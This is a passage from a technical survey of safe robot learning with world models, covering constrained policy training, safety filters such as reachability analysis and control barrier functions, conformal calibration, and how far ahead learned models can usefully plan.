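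The chosen policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, half the limit, but in more than a tenth of all simulated attempts on the main test, it completed the task and hit an obstacle on the way. The limit applied to probabilities that a network assigned to imagined movements, and *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting it does not show that the policy would meet a limit on real collisions. The evidence for the adaptive multiplier is also weak. In one test task, removing the multiplier lowered collision-free success only from 48% to 46%, whereas removing the contact predictor lowered it to 38%.

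### Learning to walk from recordings

Policies trained inside a learned model can already control real legged robots. *Robotic World Model* (2025) trained a model on simulator data, and the resulting policies controlled the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. While the policy learned, new simulator data corrected the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) removed this correction. Its policy learns entirely from a fixed set of recordings, so it cannot test the model's predictions by trying actions outside the model.

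Their model reads the last 32 observations and predicts the next one with an ensemble of five networks that share most of their layers. The variance among the five predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. Training subtracts a weighted multiple of this variance from the reward at every simulated step. In their test on ANYmal D, the variance rose along with the true prediction error as the rollout got longer.

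In each round of training, 4,096 simulated robots walk for 100 time steps of 0.02 seconds. That is 2.3 hours of practice per round, or about 237 days over the 2,500 rounds in the published settings. The underlying recordings contain 6 million transitions, or 33 hours.

The uncertainty penalty needs the right weight. With a weight of 1, the simulated reward rose steadily and the policy also did well under the true dynamics. With a smaller weight, the policy earned high rewards in the model by exploiting the model's errors. According to ETH Zurich, where the team works, such policies make the real robot walk unsteadily, collide with things or stop walking altogether. With too large a weight, the robot mostly stands still. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, and the penalty measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which only sometimes means that it is dangerous.

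Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a Dyna-style method that cuts a rollout short when the model becomes too uncertain. With this method, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant correction, learned to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy clearly outperformed a nonlinear model predictive controller. The robot collected the driving data itself, alternating with training on a computing cluster, so early, less competent policies also ran on the hardware.

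### Where the failures come from

A model can predict a failure only if its data contain similar failures or if someone has specified what counts as one. Latyshev and colleagues describe this as a conflict, because an accurate model requires visits to unsafe states, but a robot can avoid all of those states only if they are already known. In their experiments, unsafe steps were much rarer than safe ones, so the predictions of cost improved slowly.

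Li and colleagues ran into this problem on the real ANYmal. They recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions, with a competent policy. To protect the robot, the software calculated where each random velocity command would take it and drew another command if that lay outside a safe rectangle. After several failed draws, it sent the robot back towards the centre. The recordings therefore contained no falls or collisions. A model trained only on them gave reasonable results, but policy training was not fully stable. The recordings also lacked labels for knee and foot contacts, which the reward depends on. Li and colleagues recommend adding simulator data, which include these labels.

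Examples of failures most often come from simulators. For each group of four tasks, *SafeDojo* used 750 simulated trajectories with collisions and 750 without. It used only 50 real demonstrations per task, all without collisions. A real arm that collides once in every hundred episodes would need 75,000 episodes to produce 750 collisions, which is 52 days of continuous operation at a minute per episode. But the contact predictor learns collisions as the simulator models them. If glasses slide in the simulator but tip over in reality, the policy learns to push them gently aside. *SafeDojo* also records only whether contact occurred, so a light touch and a hard blow get the same label.

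A team can collect real failures with little damage, for example by having a robot arm practise with plastic cups at low speed over a soft mat. The data then include real friction and tipping, though a light cup falls more easily than a full glass. Failed attempts also accumulate in ordinary use, and V-JEPA 2-AC's training recordings included some. Most of these failures will be missed grasps, and recordings of serious accidents remain rare because operators try to prevent them.

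A robot can learn to avoid some accidents without any examples of them in its training data. A model trained only on careful reaches can still learn how far the hand moves with each command. If the designer penalizes coming within 2 cm of the glass, the model has to predict only the distance, not how glass breaks. This works when the designer can identify the hazard in advance and set the limit well before the damage starts. It is harder for a spill, which depends on how full the glass is and how fast the arm carries it.

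A robot can also approach failure gradually, starting where it knows it is safe and extending that region as it collects data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* assumes that the dynamics and the cost change no faster than a known rate, so observations of safe states limit how bad neighbouring states can be. But when someone gradually tilts a glass, a tiny difference in angle near the tipping point determines whether it falls. The designer would need to know a rate high enough to cover this jump, and the robot would then have to stay far from any tilt it had not yet tried.

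When there is no data about failures, training can treat unfamiliar states as if they were failures. Li and colleagues discourage these states with their penalty. Frauenknecht and colleagues' stricter method, Dyna-SAuR, counts leaving the region where the model is reliable as a failure, like a fall. The robot is overcautious at first, but the permitted region grows as the robot gathers data.

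## Checking another controller's actions: safety filters

A policy trained inside a world model can still propose a harmful movement on a real robot, but a safety filter can catch that movement before it reaches the motors. The filter can check actions from any source, including a person with a joystick, and its designer doesn't need to understand how that source works.

### Failure, backup and recovery

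Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe the basic construction, which they take from work by Thomas Gurriet and colleagues. The designer supplies three things:

- a *failure set*, which contains the states that must never occur
- a *backup policy*, a fixed behaviour that takes over when the filter refuses an action
- a resting set, which contains no failures and which the machine never leaves under the backup policy (the role that a terminal set plays in model predictive control)

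For the cart that rolls towards a wall, the failure set is every position beyond the wall, the backup policy is full braking at 5 m/s², and the resting set is standing still in front of the wall. A state is *recoverable* if running the backup policy from that state avoids the failure set for a fixed number of steps and ends in the resting set. For the cart, this condition is again v² ≤ 10d.

The filter simulates one step of the proposed action. If the resulting state is recoverable, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy. Suppose a remote driver lets the cart coast at 10 m/s. At 11 m from the wall, the filter accepts, because the cart will be at 10 m after the step and can still stop. At 10 m, the filter brakes instead, because coasting would leave the cart 9 m from the wall, and it needs 10 m to stop.

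If the model is exact, a machine that starts in a recoverable state stays safe forever. The proof is the shifted-plan argument from predictive control, except that the plan comes from the backup policy instead of a search. The filter accepts a proposed action only if the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the action, the machine takes the first step of a backup rollout that avoids the failure set and ends in the resting set. The rest of that rollout is still safe, and one more backup step stays in the resting set, so the new state is also recoverable. The machine therefore always remains in recoverable states, none of which are in the failure set.

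The argument requires a deterministic model and a backup action that depends only on the state. It holds regardless of the quality of the proposals.

The quality of the backup policy matters. If the cart's backup braked at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the filter would have to intervene twice as far from the wall. For some tasks, the obvious backup of stopping immediately is wrong. For example, an arm carrying a full glass quickly will spill the water if it stops abruptly.

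### Searching for a plan, or preparing the answer

The *predictive safety filter*, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed, searches for a safe continuation at every step instead of testing a single backup. It solves a model predictive control problem with an unusual cost:

minimise ‖a₀ − a_prop‖²

where a_prop is the proposed action and a₀ is the first action of a plan. As usual, the plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a terminal set. The cost contains no reward for progress, since the other controller takes care of that. If some acceptable plan begins with the proposed action, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged. If none does, the filter applies the nearest action that begins an acceptable plan.

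The correction can therefore be small. If the cart is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the driver proposes to coast, a filter with a fixed backup brakes at the full 5 m/s². The predictive filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s², just enough to keep the cart recoverable. The search can also find an escape that a fixed backup misses, such as steering round an obstacle when it is too late to brake. But the machine has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and nonlinear dynamics make that problem harder.

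*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis* does most of the work in advance. The designer chooses a safety margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative in the failure set and nowhere else. For the cart, ℓ can be the distance d to the wall. The value of a state is then the lower of today's margin and the best value that the machine can reach next:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If that margin falls below zero even once, V(s) is negative, however large the margin is at other times. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead, so high rewards at other times can outweigh the penalty for a collision.

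For the moving cart, V = d − v²/10 is the distance from the wall at which the cart would stop under full braking. At 12 m and 10 m/s, the value is 2. Full braking leads to a state whose value is also 2, while coasting leads to one whose value is 1. The recursion gives min{12, 2} = 2, which matches the formula. At 9 m and 10 m/s, the value is −1, so a crash is unavoidable even though the cart hasn't hit anything yet.

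This method needs no hand-made backup policy, because the action that leads to the highest value serves as one. The states with V ≥ 0 also form the largest set in which any controller could keep the machine safe. At run time the filter only has to look up a value, but someone must first compute V for every state. With 50 grid points per variable, a car described by two coordinates and a heading has 125,000 cells. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so its grid would have about 6 × 10²³ cells. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, which means giving up the safety guarantee.

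A filter that switches to the backup only when V reaches zero does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes with full force. A *control barrier function* makes it act earlier and more gently. This is a function B that is negative in every failure state, and for which some action always satisfies

B(f(s, a)) ≥ αB(s)

with α between 0 and 1. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposal that meets this condition. If B is zero or more now, it will be zero or more at the next step, so the machine stays out of the failure set. A reachability value can serve as B if the condition applies only where B ≥ 0. With α = 0.9, the cart may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step. At 20 m and 10 m/s it may coast, because the margin falls from 10 to 9. At 19 m the filter starts to brake at about 0.5 m/s².

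| Filter | Prepared in advance | Computed at each step | If it rejects the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed backup | Backup policy and resting set | One rollout | Applies the backup |
| Predictive safety filter | Terminal set and its controller | An optimisation over a whole plan | Applies the nearest action that begins a safe plan |
| Reachability value | The value of every state | One value | Applies the action with the highest value |
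| Control barrier function | The barrier function | An optimisation over one action | Applies the nearest action that meets the condition |

### Filters for spills

A single inequality defines the cart's failure set, but nobody can write one for sweets spilling from a bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) apply the reachability recursion to the latent states of a world model. They train this model on varied recordings, including successes, random movements and failures. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) that is negative for the latent states of images labeled as failed. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces a value function and a backup policy.

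The labels mark only images where the sweets are already on the table. The recursion finds the earlier states from which a spill is unavoidable. If an arm yanks the closed end of an open bag upwards, the sweets may still be inside for a moment, but no later movement can keep them there. If the world model has learned this, every rollout from that moment ends in a state the classifier counts as failed, so the value is already negative.

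In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. According to Nakamura and colleagues, the filter corrected a human operator's movements only where they would have caused a spill. It made a weaker imitation-trained policy safer, did not hinder a good one, and still worked with new bag colours and backgrounds. These hardware findings are largely qualitative. The main figures are a 63.6% reduction in failures compared with an unfiltered imitation policy, and an F1 score of 0.984 for recognising unsafe states (1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms). Even a perfectly computed value would guarantee safety only in the world as the model and the classifier represent it.

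Preventing a spill is also easier than lifting the bag without one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) used the Skittles bag again, with an imitation policy deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. A filter that switched to the backup policy prevented every spill, but the robot still succeeded in only 38% of trials and stalled in the rest. The paper's new filter, LatentCBF, also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

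LatentCBF makes small corrections with a control barrier function, which required two changes in training. A classifier's output jumps from safe to failed, so a value function built on it gives every action almost the same score until failure is close. LatentCBF penalizes steep changes in the margin, which gives the filter a gradual signal from the same yes-or-no labels. The value function must also score actions that the task policy is likely to propose, but ordinary training uses mainly the backup policy's cautious actions, so LatentCBF trains on equal shares of actions from the two policies.

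At run time, the filter draws thousands of actions from a mixture of the two policies, discards those that fail the barrier condition, and executes the remaining action closest to the one the task policy proposed. If none remains, it uses the backup policy. A network that maps a latent state and an action directly to a value can score 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. When the filter ran the world model for each action instead, 30 actions took 115 milliseconds, and 50 exceeded the graphics card's memory.

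Zero spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of trials from one of the three starting positions, partly because its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that were not in the imitation policy's training data.

### How often an unsafe action gets through

A learned filter gives each action a score and needs a threshold for refusing actions. Mootz and colleagues set this threshold by conformal calibration. Suppose a high score means danger, and a team wants the filter to accept at most 5% of unsafe actions. The team collects 99 unsafe actions that were not used in training, scores them with the filter, and takes the fifth-smallest score as the threshold. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold.

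This works because a new unsafe action of the same kind, if nothing distinguishes it from the 99 calibration actions, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores. The filter accepts the new action only if its score is below the fifth-smallest calibration score. At most four calibration scores are then lower, so the new score is in one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, for n calibration actions and a permitted error rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

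Even an inaccurate filter meets this bound, but it typically refuses more safe actions than an accurate one. The bound and the proof about recoverable states together imply that an unsafe proposal takes the machine out of the recoverable set with a probability of at most 5%, provided the backup policy works as the proof assumes.

This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have collected. For nine out of ten sets of 99, the filter's true error rate is between about 2% and 9%. The 5% is also an average over all kinds of unsafe action. If 4% of unsafe actions involve a glass hidden behind a kettle, the filter can accept every one of those and still meet the bound. The bound applies to each unsafe proposal, not to a whole day's work, so the risk builds up as it does with a chance constraint at each step.

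The bound can fail when a planner chooses the actions. The ranking argument requires the new action to come from the same source as the calibration actions, which Mootz and colleagues took from recordings of random movements, and a planner doesn't act at random. Suppose a planner simulates 300 pushes, of which 100 are unsafe, and executes the one with the best predicted result among those the filter accepts. A filter that catches 95% of the unsafe pushes lets about five through. If the planner predicts good results for hard pushes, and hard pushes are also dangerous, the push it executes may be one of those five almost every time. Mootz and colleagues list extending the bound to actions proposed by a planner as future work.

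### Showing the filter what to avoid

The filters for the Skittles bag guard against only one kind of failure, which is fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person specify the failure at run time with an image. For example, to keep a robot from sweeping objects into one corner of a table, the person supplies an image with objects in that corner. The filter then treats every state too similar to the image as a failure.

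Similarity between the world model's own latent states was a poor measure of what matters for safety, here the positions of the objects. AnySafe therefore trains another network, a projector, to make similarity reflect those positions. Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold using pairs of images that people would count as showing the same failure. During training, AnySafe uses random images from the recordings as the failures to avoid, so that it can later handle a new failure without retraining.

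In a simulated driving task, the backup policy avoided the specified obstacle region from 92.4% of starting states that were truly safe, compared with 83.6% without the projector. A latent filter trained for a single fixed region reached 90.8%, so the ability to adapt to different regions caused no measurable loss. A filter that could also adapt to new regions, but used the car's true state instead of images, reached 98.8%.

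Agrawal and colleagues then replayed 30 recorded sweeping movements on a Franka arm, each heading for a forbidden region. They compared AnySafe with whichever of three fixed filters, each trained for one region, best matched the picture. AnySafe succeeded more often. In a separate demonstration, the forbidden region lay between two of the regions the fixed filters were trained for, and only AnySafe detected the danger.

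The calibration covers only the similarity measure, but AnySafe applies the same threshold to a learned value function, which has its own errors. The method also depends on detailed position labels, and it can only adapt to pictures like those in the world model's training data.

### When the world model is wrong

A value function trained inside a world model reproduces the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a tilted vase won't fall over, the filter will let the arm tilt it. UNISafe, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, therefore treats unfamiliar latent states as failures. When the networks in an ensemble disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, the safety margin becomes negative, and the value function learns to avoid those states as it avoids spills.

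This only helps if the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it. All the networks made the same wrong prediction, and the car hit an obstacle while UNISafe was checking its actions.

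Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's error directly, by comparing the latent state that the model predicted at each step with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction. The filter then searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to judge the proposed action. When the model has been accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

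The radius is set by a version of conformal calibration that updates at every step and aims for a chosen share of errors to exceed the radius, 20% in the robot experiments. An error larger than the radius lowers the target percentage by four points, which enlarges the ball, and a step without one raises it by one point. A cap calibrated on earlier recordings stops the ball from growing so large that most of its latent states correspond to nothing real.

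The first manipulation test was a simulation in which a robot arm, guided by an imitation policy, had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with the original latent filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, with UNISafe, and with ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold when the value function's estimates are inconsistent. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the world model's time step, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures then, but it often brought the robot to a standstill.

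In the hardware test, a Franka arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed elsewhere. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 movements that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded, under each of three conditions and with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued a significant number of failing throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others, but it was still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

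Replays show whether a filter can interrupt a bad movement, but a recorded movement cannot adapt after the interruption as a live policy would. The case for the method rests on the experiments, because the mathematical guarantee adds little. With the hardware settings and a run of 100 steps, the guarantee is that, with a probability of 75%, the prediction error will exceed the ball's radius in at most 62% of the steps. It also assumes that the run resembles the calibration recordings, and Cao and Bansal concede that the filter's own rescue movements can break this assumption.

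Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, prepare for the error in advance. Their method, LUCID, is a version of robust control for latent states. Many world models predict a probability distribution over the next latent state. LUCID trains an opponent that shifts this distribution towards the most dangerous outcome, while the backup policy learns to stay safe anyway:

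V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over d of E[V(z′)] }

Here d is the opponent's shift, z′ is the next latent state under that shift, and E is the average over the shifted distribution. Without limits, the opponent could make a block fall through the table, so LUCID penalises both shifts that go too far from the model's prediction and latent states that do not resemble the training data. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets both limits. Because successive steps of a recording depend on one another, each recording contributes only its largest error.

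In a simulated test, an arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The simulator varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness, which the robot could not see. Seo and Bajcsy ran 2,000 attempts for each of two policies, with these rates of failure / success:

| Filter | Policy trained on rewards | Policy trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% / 44% | 42% / 55% |
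| Ordinary latent filter | 54% / 45% | 40% / 56% |
| Worst of several sampled predictions | 50% / 46% | 48% / 46% |
| LUCID without the resemblance limit | 43% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| LUCID | 19% / 73% | 24% / 63% |

The ordinary filter made almost no difference. It scores an action by the average of its predicted outcomes, which can look safe even when some blocks would slide off. Sampling several predictions and taking the worst did little better, because a few samples can easily miss a rare bad outcome. Without the resemblance limit, the opponent generated impossible accidents, and no attempt succeeded. LUCID also helped when the block's properties never changed. With the policy trained on rewards, failures fell from 39% under the ordinary filter to 18% under LUCID, probably because small differences in the blocks' angle and position are hard to see on camera but affect what happens next.

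Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different settings of the physics. LUCID raised the number that avoided failure in all 20 settings from 10 without a filter to 77. The share of replays that completed the task hardly changed, going from 33% to 34%, so LUCID mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts.

Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID's filter on a real Franka arm that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. Tape on the spatula changed the friction. They report that the filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test without a filter, they used the same pessimistic predictions to choose among eight movements proposed by the vision-language-action model π0.5, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70%. The second test had 20 trials per method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

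LUCID can prepare only for outcomes that its world model has learned to represent. If the recordings contain no slippery spatula, the opponent has no data from which to predict how the egg would slide on one. Cao and Bansal's filter can respond to a change that was absent from the recordings, but only after the change has caused a prediction error.

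## How far ahead a model can usefully look

With a longer horizon, a controller can detect dangers that it would otherwise miss, such as the wall that the cart could no longer avoid. But each added step takes time to compute and is predicted from earlier predictions, so errors can build up. The useful length also depends on whether the rollout is used to reject dangerous plans or to find a way to a distant goal, because these two uses fail for different reasons.

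### How much risk a rollout can miss

If a world model predicts a probability for every possible next state, these probabilities can be used to calculate a plan's chance of violating a constraint within H steps. The real chance may be higher than the calculated one, but only by a limited amount.

How far ahead a model can usefully look depends on the *total variation distance* between its prediction and the truth, which is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the same event. If the model predicts a 2% chance that a glass will tip in the next step and the true chance is 3%, the distance is at least 1 percentage point. We assume this distance is at most ε in every state the plan can reach.

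Now run the model and the real robot side by side, from the same state and with the same plan. Two distributions within ε of each other overlap by at least 1 − ε, so it is possible to pair their random outcomes in such a way that both runs reach the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The same holds for the next step, and so on. The two runs therefore coincide for all H steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^H. While they coincide, a violation in the real run is also a violation in the simulated one. The real robot can violate a constraint that the simulated robot respects only if the runs have separated, so

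P_real(violation) ≤ P_model(violation) + 1 − (1 − ε)^H

The last part is the risk that the rollout can miss, here in percentage points:

| Error per step, ε | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 | 18.2 | 39.5 | 63.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The limit can't be made smaller without knowing more about the error. If a glass has a 1% chance of slipping from the gripper at each step and the model leaves out slipping, the predicted risk of a slip over 50 steps is zero, while the real risk is 39.5%.

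Suppose a designer allows a 5% risk per plan. If the model's error per step is ε = 1%, the controller cannot approve any plan longer than five steps, even if the model predicts no risk. To keep the missed risk of a 50-step plan below 1 percentage point, the error per step would have to be about 0.02%, or one outcome in 5,000. Frequent replanning helps only in part. It restarts the rollout from a measured state, so the robot never carries out step 50 of an old plan, but judging whether the first action leads to failure later still depends on the whole 50-step rollout.

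The bound is closely related to the *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning that limits the gap between a policy's expected total reward in a model and its real value. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the predicted total over H steps can be wrong by up to εH(H − 1)/2, because every reward after the predicted and real trajectories separate may be wrong. For 50 steps and ε = 1%, that is about 12, when the maximum total is 50. The lemma's limit grows with the square of the horizon, but the error in the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the horizon, because a violation either happens or doesn't.

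### Why ε is hard to measure

The bound requires the model's error to be small in every state that the plan reaches. Training loss is an average over recordings, so it can be low even if the model is always wrong next to the glass.

Testing individual states takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an unpredicted outcome occurs less than 1% of the time, an engineer must repeat one action from one state about 300 times without seeing that outcome. Lowering the limit to 0.02% takes about 15,000 repetitions. A robot in a kitchen can rarely collect this data because it hardly ever returns to exactly the same state.

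Many world models also predict a single next state rather than probabilities. If LeWorldModel's prediction is even slightly wrong, it has no overlap with the true next state, so ε is 100% and the bound is useless. For such a model, an engineer has to bound the size of the error and track how it grows from step to step, as the tube methods do.

Some methods try to detect when a model's predictions are unreliable. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) uses a second network to infer which action would have caused each predicted transition. If that action differs from the one the planner gave the model, the prediction is suspect. But two networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) trains an ensemble so that its predicted variance grows with the prediction horizon. A planner could stop a rollout when the variance becomes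 too large. However, the reported gains are in control performance, and the variance can still be smaller than the real error even if it grows with the horizon.

### Accurate predictions and poor decisions

Low prediction error does not guarantee good decisions either. Suppose an arm has to stay at least 2 cm from a glass, and two possible reaches have true clearances of 1.5 and 4 cm. Model A predicts 2.1 and 4 cm, an average error of 0.3 cm. Model B predicts 1 and 7 cm, an average error of 1.75 cm. A controller using model A accepts the unsafe reach, while one using model B rejects it and accepts the safe one, even though model B's average error is almost six times larger.

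Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020. Training improves the accuracy of the next prediction, but the robot needs good decisions, and more accurate predictions do not always lead to better ones. Hou and colleagues likewise hold that the quality of a robot's predictions matters only to the extent that it helps the robot act.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) compared trained versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot has to reach a target that may be in another room, behind a door. The targets were 100 steps away. The version with the largest one-step error, 0.829, reached 80% of them, while a version with an error of 0.116 reached only 26%. A third version, with an error of 0.410, reached 14%, which contradicts Singh's conclusion that long-range success falls as accuracy rises. Because each version was trained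 once, the comparison shows only that one-step error is a poor guide to long-range planning.

### When the goal lies beyond the rollout

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far ahead a world model can guide a robot arm. They trained predictors on five existing image encoders and tested them on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons. Each model simulated five control steps, first with the actions an expert took next and then with each of 100 random alternatives. They scored each sequence by how close its predicted latent states came to the image the expert reached a given number of steps later. A model passed at that many steps ahead if, on average, at most 10 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's.

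The predictors passed for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on the encoder, but an expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range. With the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps raised the range from five to ten steps, and training on twenty-step rollouts did not raise it further.

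Alrasheed and colleagues then eliminated prediction error by planning with the simulator itself. With a five-step rollout, this planner succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. Planning with the learned model succeeded in 40% of attempts at twenty steps, so eliminating prediction error made almost no difference at that distance.

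The planner failed because it chose whichever actions brought the arm closest to the target within five steps. To close a drawer, the gripper may first have to move away from its final position to get in front of the handle. In that task, the expert's actions scored worse than about three quarters of the random ones when the target was twenty steps away. When the model simulated all twenty steps, the expert's actions beat every random alternative on all four tasks tested.

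Alrasheed and colleagues tested their predictors on recordings of a real WidowX arm. The predictors ranked the arm's actions reliably no more than five frames, or one second, ahead. V-JEPA 2-AC, which had not trained on these recordings, was close to chance at ten frames.

Singh also blames the way planners score their rollouts. In TwoRoom, the model version with a one-step error of 0.116 reached 94% of targets 25 steps away and 26% of those 100 steps away. The planner simulated 25 steps in both cases. The model could have predicted further ahead, because after 75 steps the error in its predicted latent state was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

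The problem was the latent-space distance that the planner minimised. It rises with the real distance up to about 80 units, levels off, then falls slightly beyond about 120 units. When the dot is far from its target, moving it further away can therefore reduce the latent distance. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts, the dot ended further from the target than it started. The latent states did contain the dot's position, which a linear formula recovered almost perfectly.

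Singh then changed only the cost function, not the model. Success at 100 steps rose from 26% to 88% when the cost was the distance between decoded positions, and to 98% (49 of 50 attempts) when it was a small network's estimate of how many steps separate two states. This network predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did. But for equally distant points, its estimate was 24% higher when a wall lay between them, and planning requires the length of the route around the wall.

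### Is the horizon or the objective to blame?

The two studies agree that better predictions alone would not have made these planners succeed, but they changed different things. If a planner's rollout reaches the goal, the planner only needs a score that shows whether the goal was reached. A planner could also find the way by looking just one step ahead if it had a perfect estimate of the remaining steps. A longer rollout and a better estimate can therefore partly replace each other, which is also why model predictive control can use either a long horizon or a terminal cost.

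The evidence that the goal lay too far beyond the rollout is broader than Singh's, since it covers sixteen tasks and includes a planner with no prediction error. Singh's evidence comes from one very simple environment, but it isolates the effect of the cost function, because the model and the rollout length stayed the same. A reasonable reading is that distance to the goal image is a bad cost function when the rollout stops well short of the goal, and that designers can either change the cost function or reduce the gap between the end of the rollout and the goal.

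Prediction error still matters when a planner looks further ahead. On eight Meta-World tasks with targets twenty steps away, Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened the rollout from five to twenty steps without using more computation. Success rose from 17% to 29% with the learned model and from 4% to 46% with the true simulator, though the two planners measured distance differently. Singh's learned cost also did much worse with the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. The latent states predicted with those weights drifted from those of real images, and the learned cost was inaccurate on them. The planner reached 34% of the distant targets with the learned cost and 70% with decoded positions.

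These findings concern progress towards a goal. A five-step rollout can still predict that the gripper will hit a glass at the third step, even if the planner badly misjudges its distance from a goal twenty steps away. The violation bound depends on the model's error and the horizon, not on the cost function. A better cost function therefore helps safety only indirectly, by letting a robot pursue distant goals with short rollouts, which are easier to trust. It doesn't predict what happens after the rollout ends. Distinguishing an expert's actions from random ones is also a far easier test than distinguishing a clearance of 1.5 cm from one of 2.5 cm.

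### Intermediate goals

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that world models make long tasks manageable by changing the unit of planning rather than simulating further. A robot can aim for a series of nearby subgoals, each within reach of a short rollout. With subgoals five steps ahead, Alrasheed and colleagues raised success on the sixteen tasks from 30% to 76%. A thirty-step rollout towards the final goal reached 47% with the same computation as the planner that scored 30%. But their subgoals came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, which a robot in a new situation doesn't have.

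*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, which finds its own subgoals. Its upper level is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample, in this case a state the robot could reach within 25 environment steps. The same noise always produces the same state, so the planner can search over noise as if it were an action. It uses the cross-entropy method to look for a chain of five such states that ends near the goal. A second search, using an ordinary world model, then finds the motor commands that lead from each state to the next.

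On Push-T with randomly chosen goals, ID-WM succeeded in 77% of attempts and a single-level planner in 21% when both received positions and angles. When given images instead, ID-WM reached only 26% of random goals. With images, it reached 50% of goals 75 steps away, while DINO-WM reached none.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the single-level planner's failures to accumulated prediction error, because three times as many replans raised its success only to 28%. That test doesn't rule out other causes. The single-level planner still drew 300 samples per iteration to search over 25-step sequences, while ID-WM used 300 samples for five steps at each level. It also still scored sequences by their distance to the goal. ID-WM's upper level has a limited range too. In a version with more varied training data, success fell from 98% with six subgoals per plan to 38% with 25.

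A robot that plans with subgoals can fail to refuse a harmful action, because the upper level predicts only where the robot will be after each stretch. The robot could break a glass on the way between two harmless subgoals. The lower level could detect this, but in ID-WM it minimizes only the distance to the next subgoal. If a designer adds constraints to the lower level, the upper level may still choose a subgoal that the robot cannot reach safely.

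### Longer jumps

Du and colleagues give a third explanation for failures at long range, that training rewards only predicting the next step. Their model, VLWM, takes a sequence of up to five action groups and directly predicts the latent state at the end. Training starts with single steps and gradually adds longer jumps. A planner can then cover the same distance with fewer predictions, for example by making long jumps at first and short ones near the end of the rollout.

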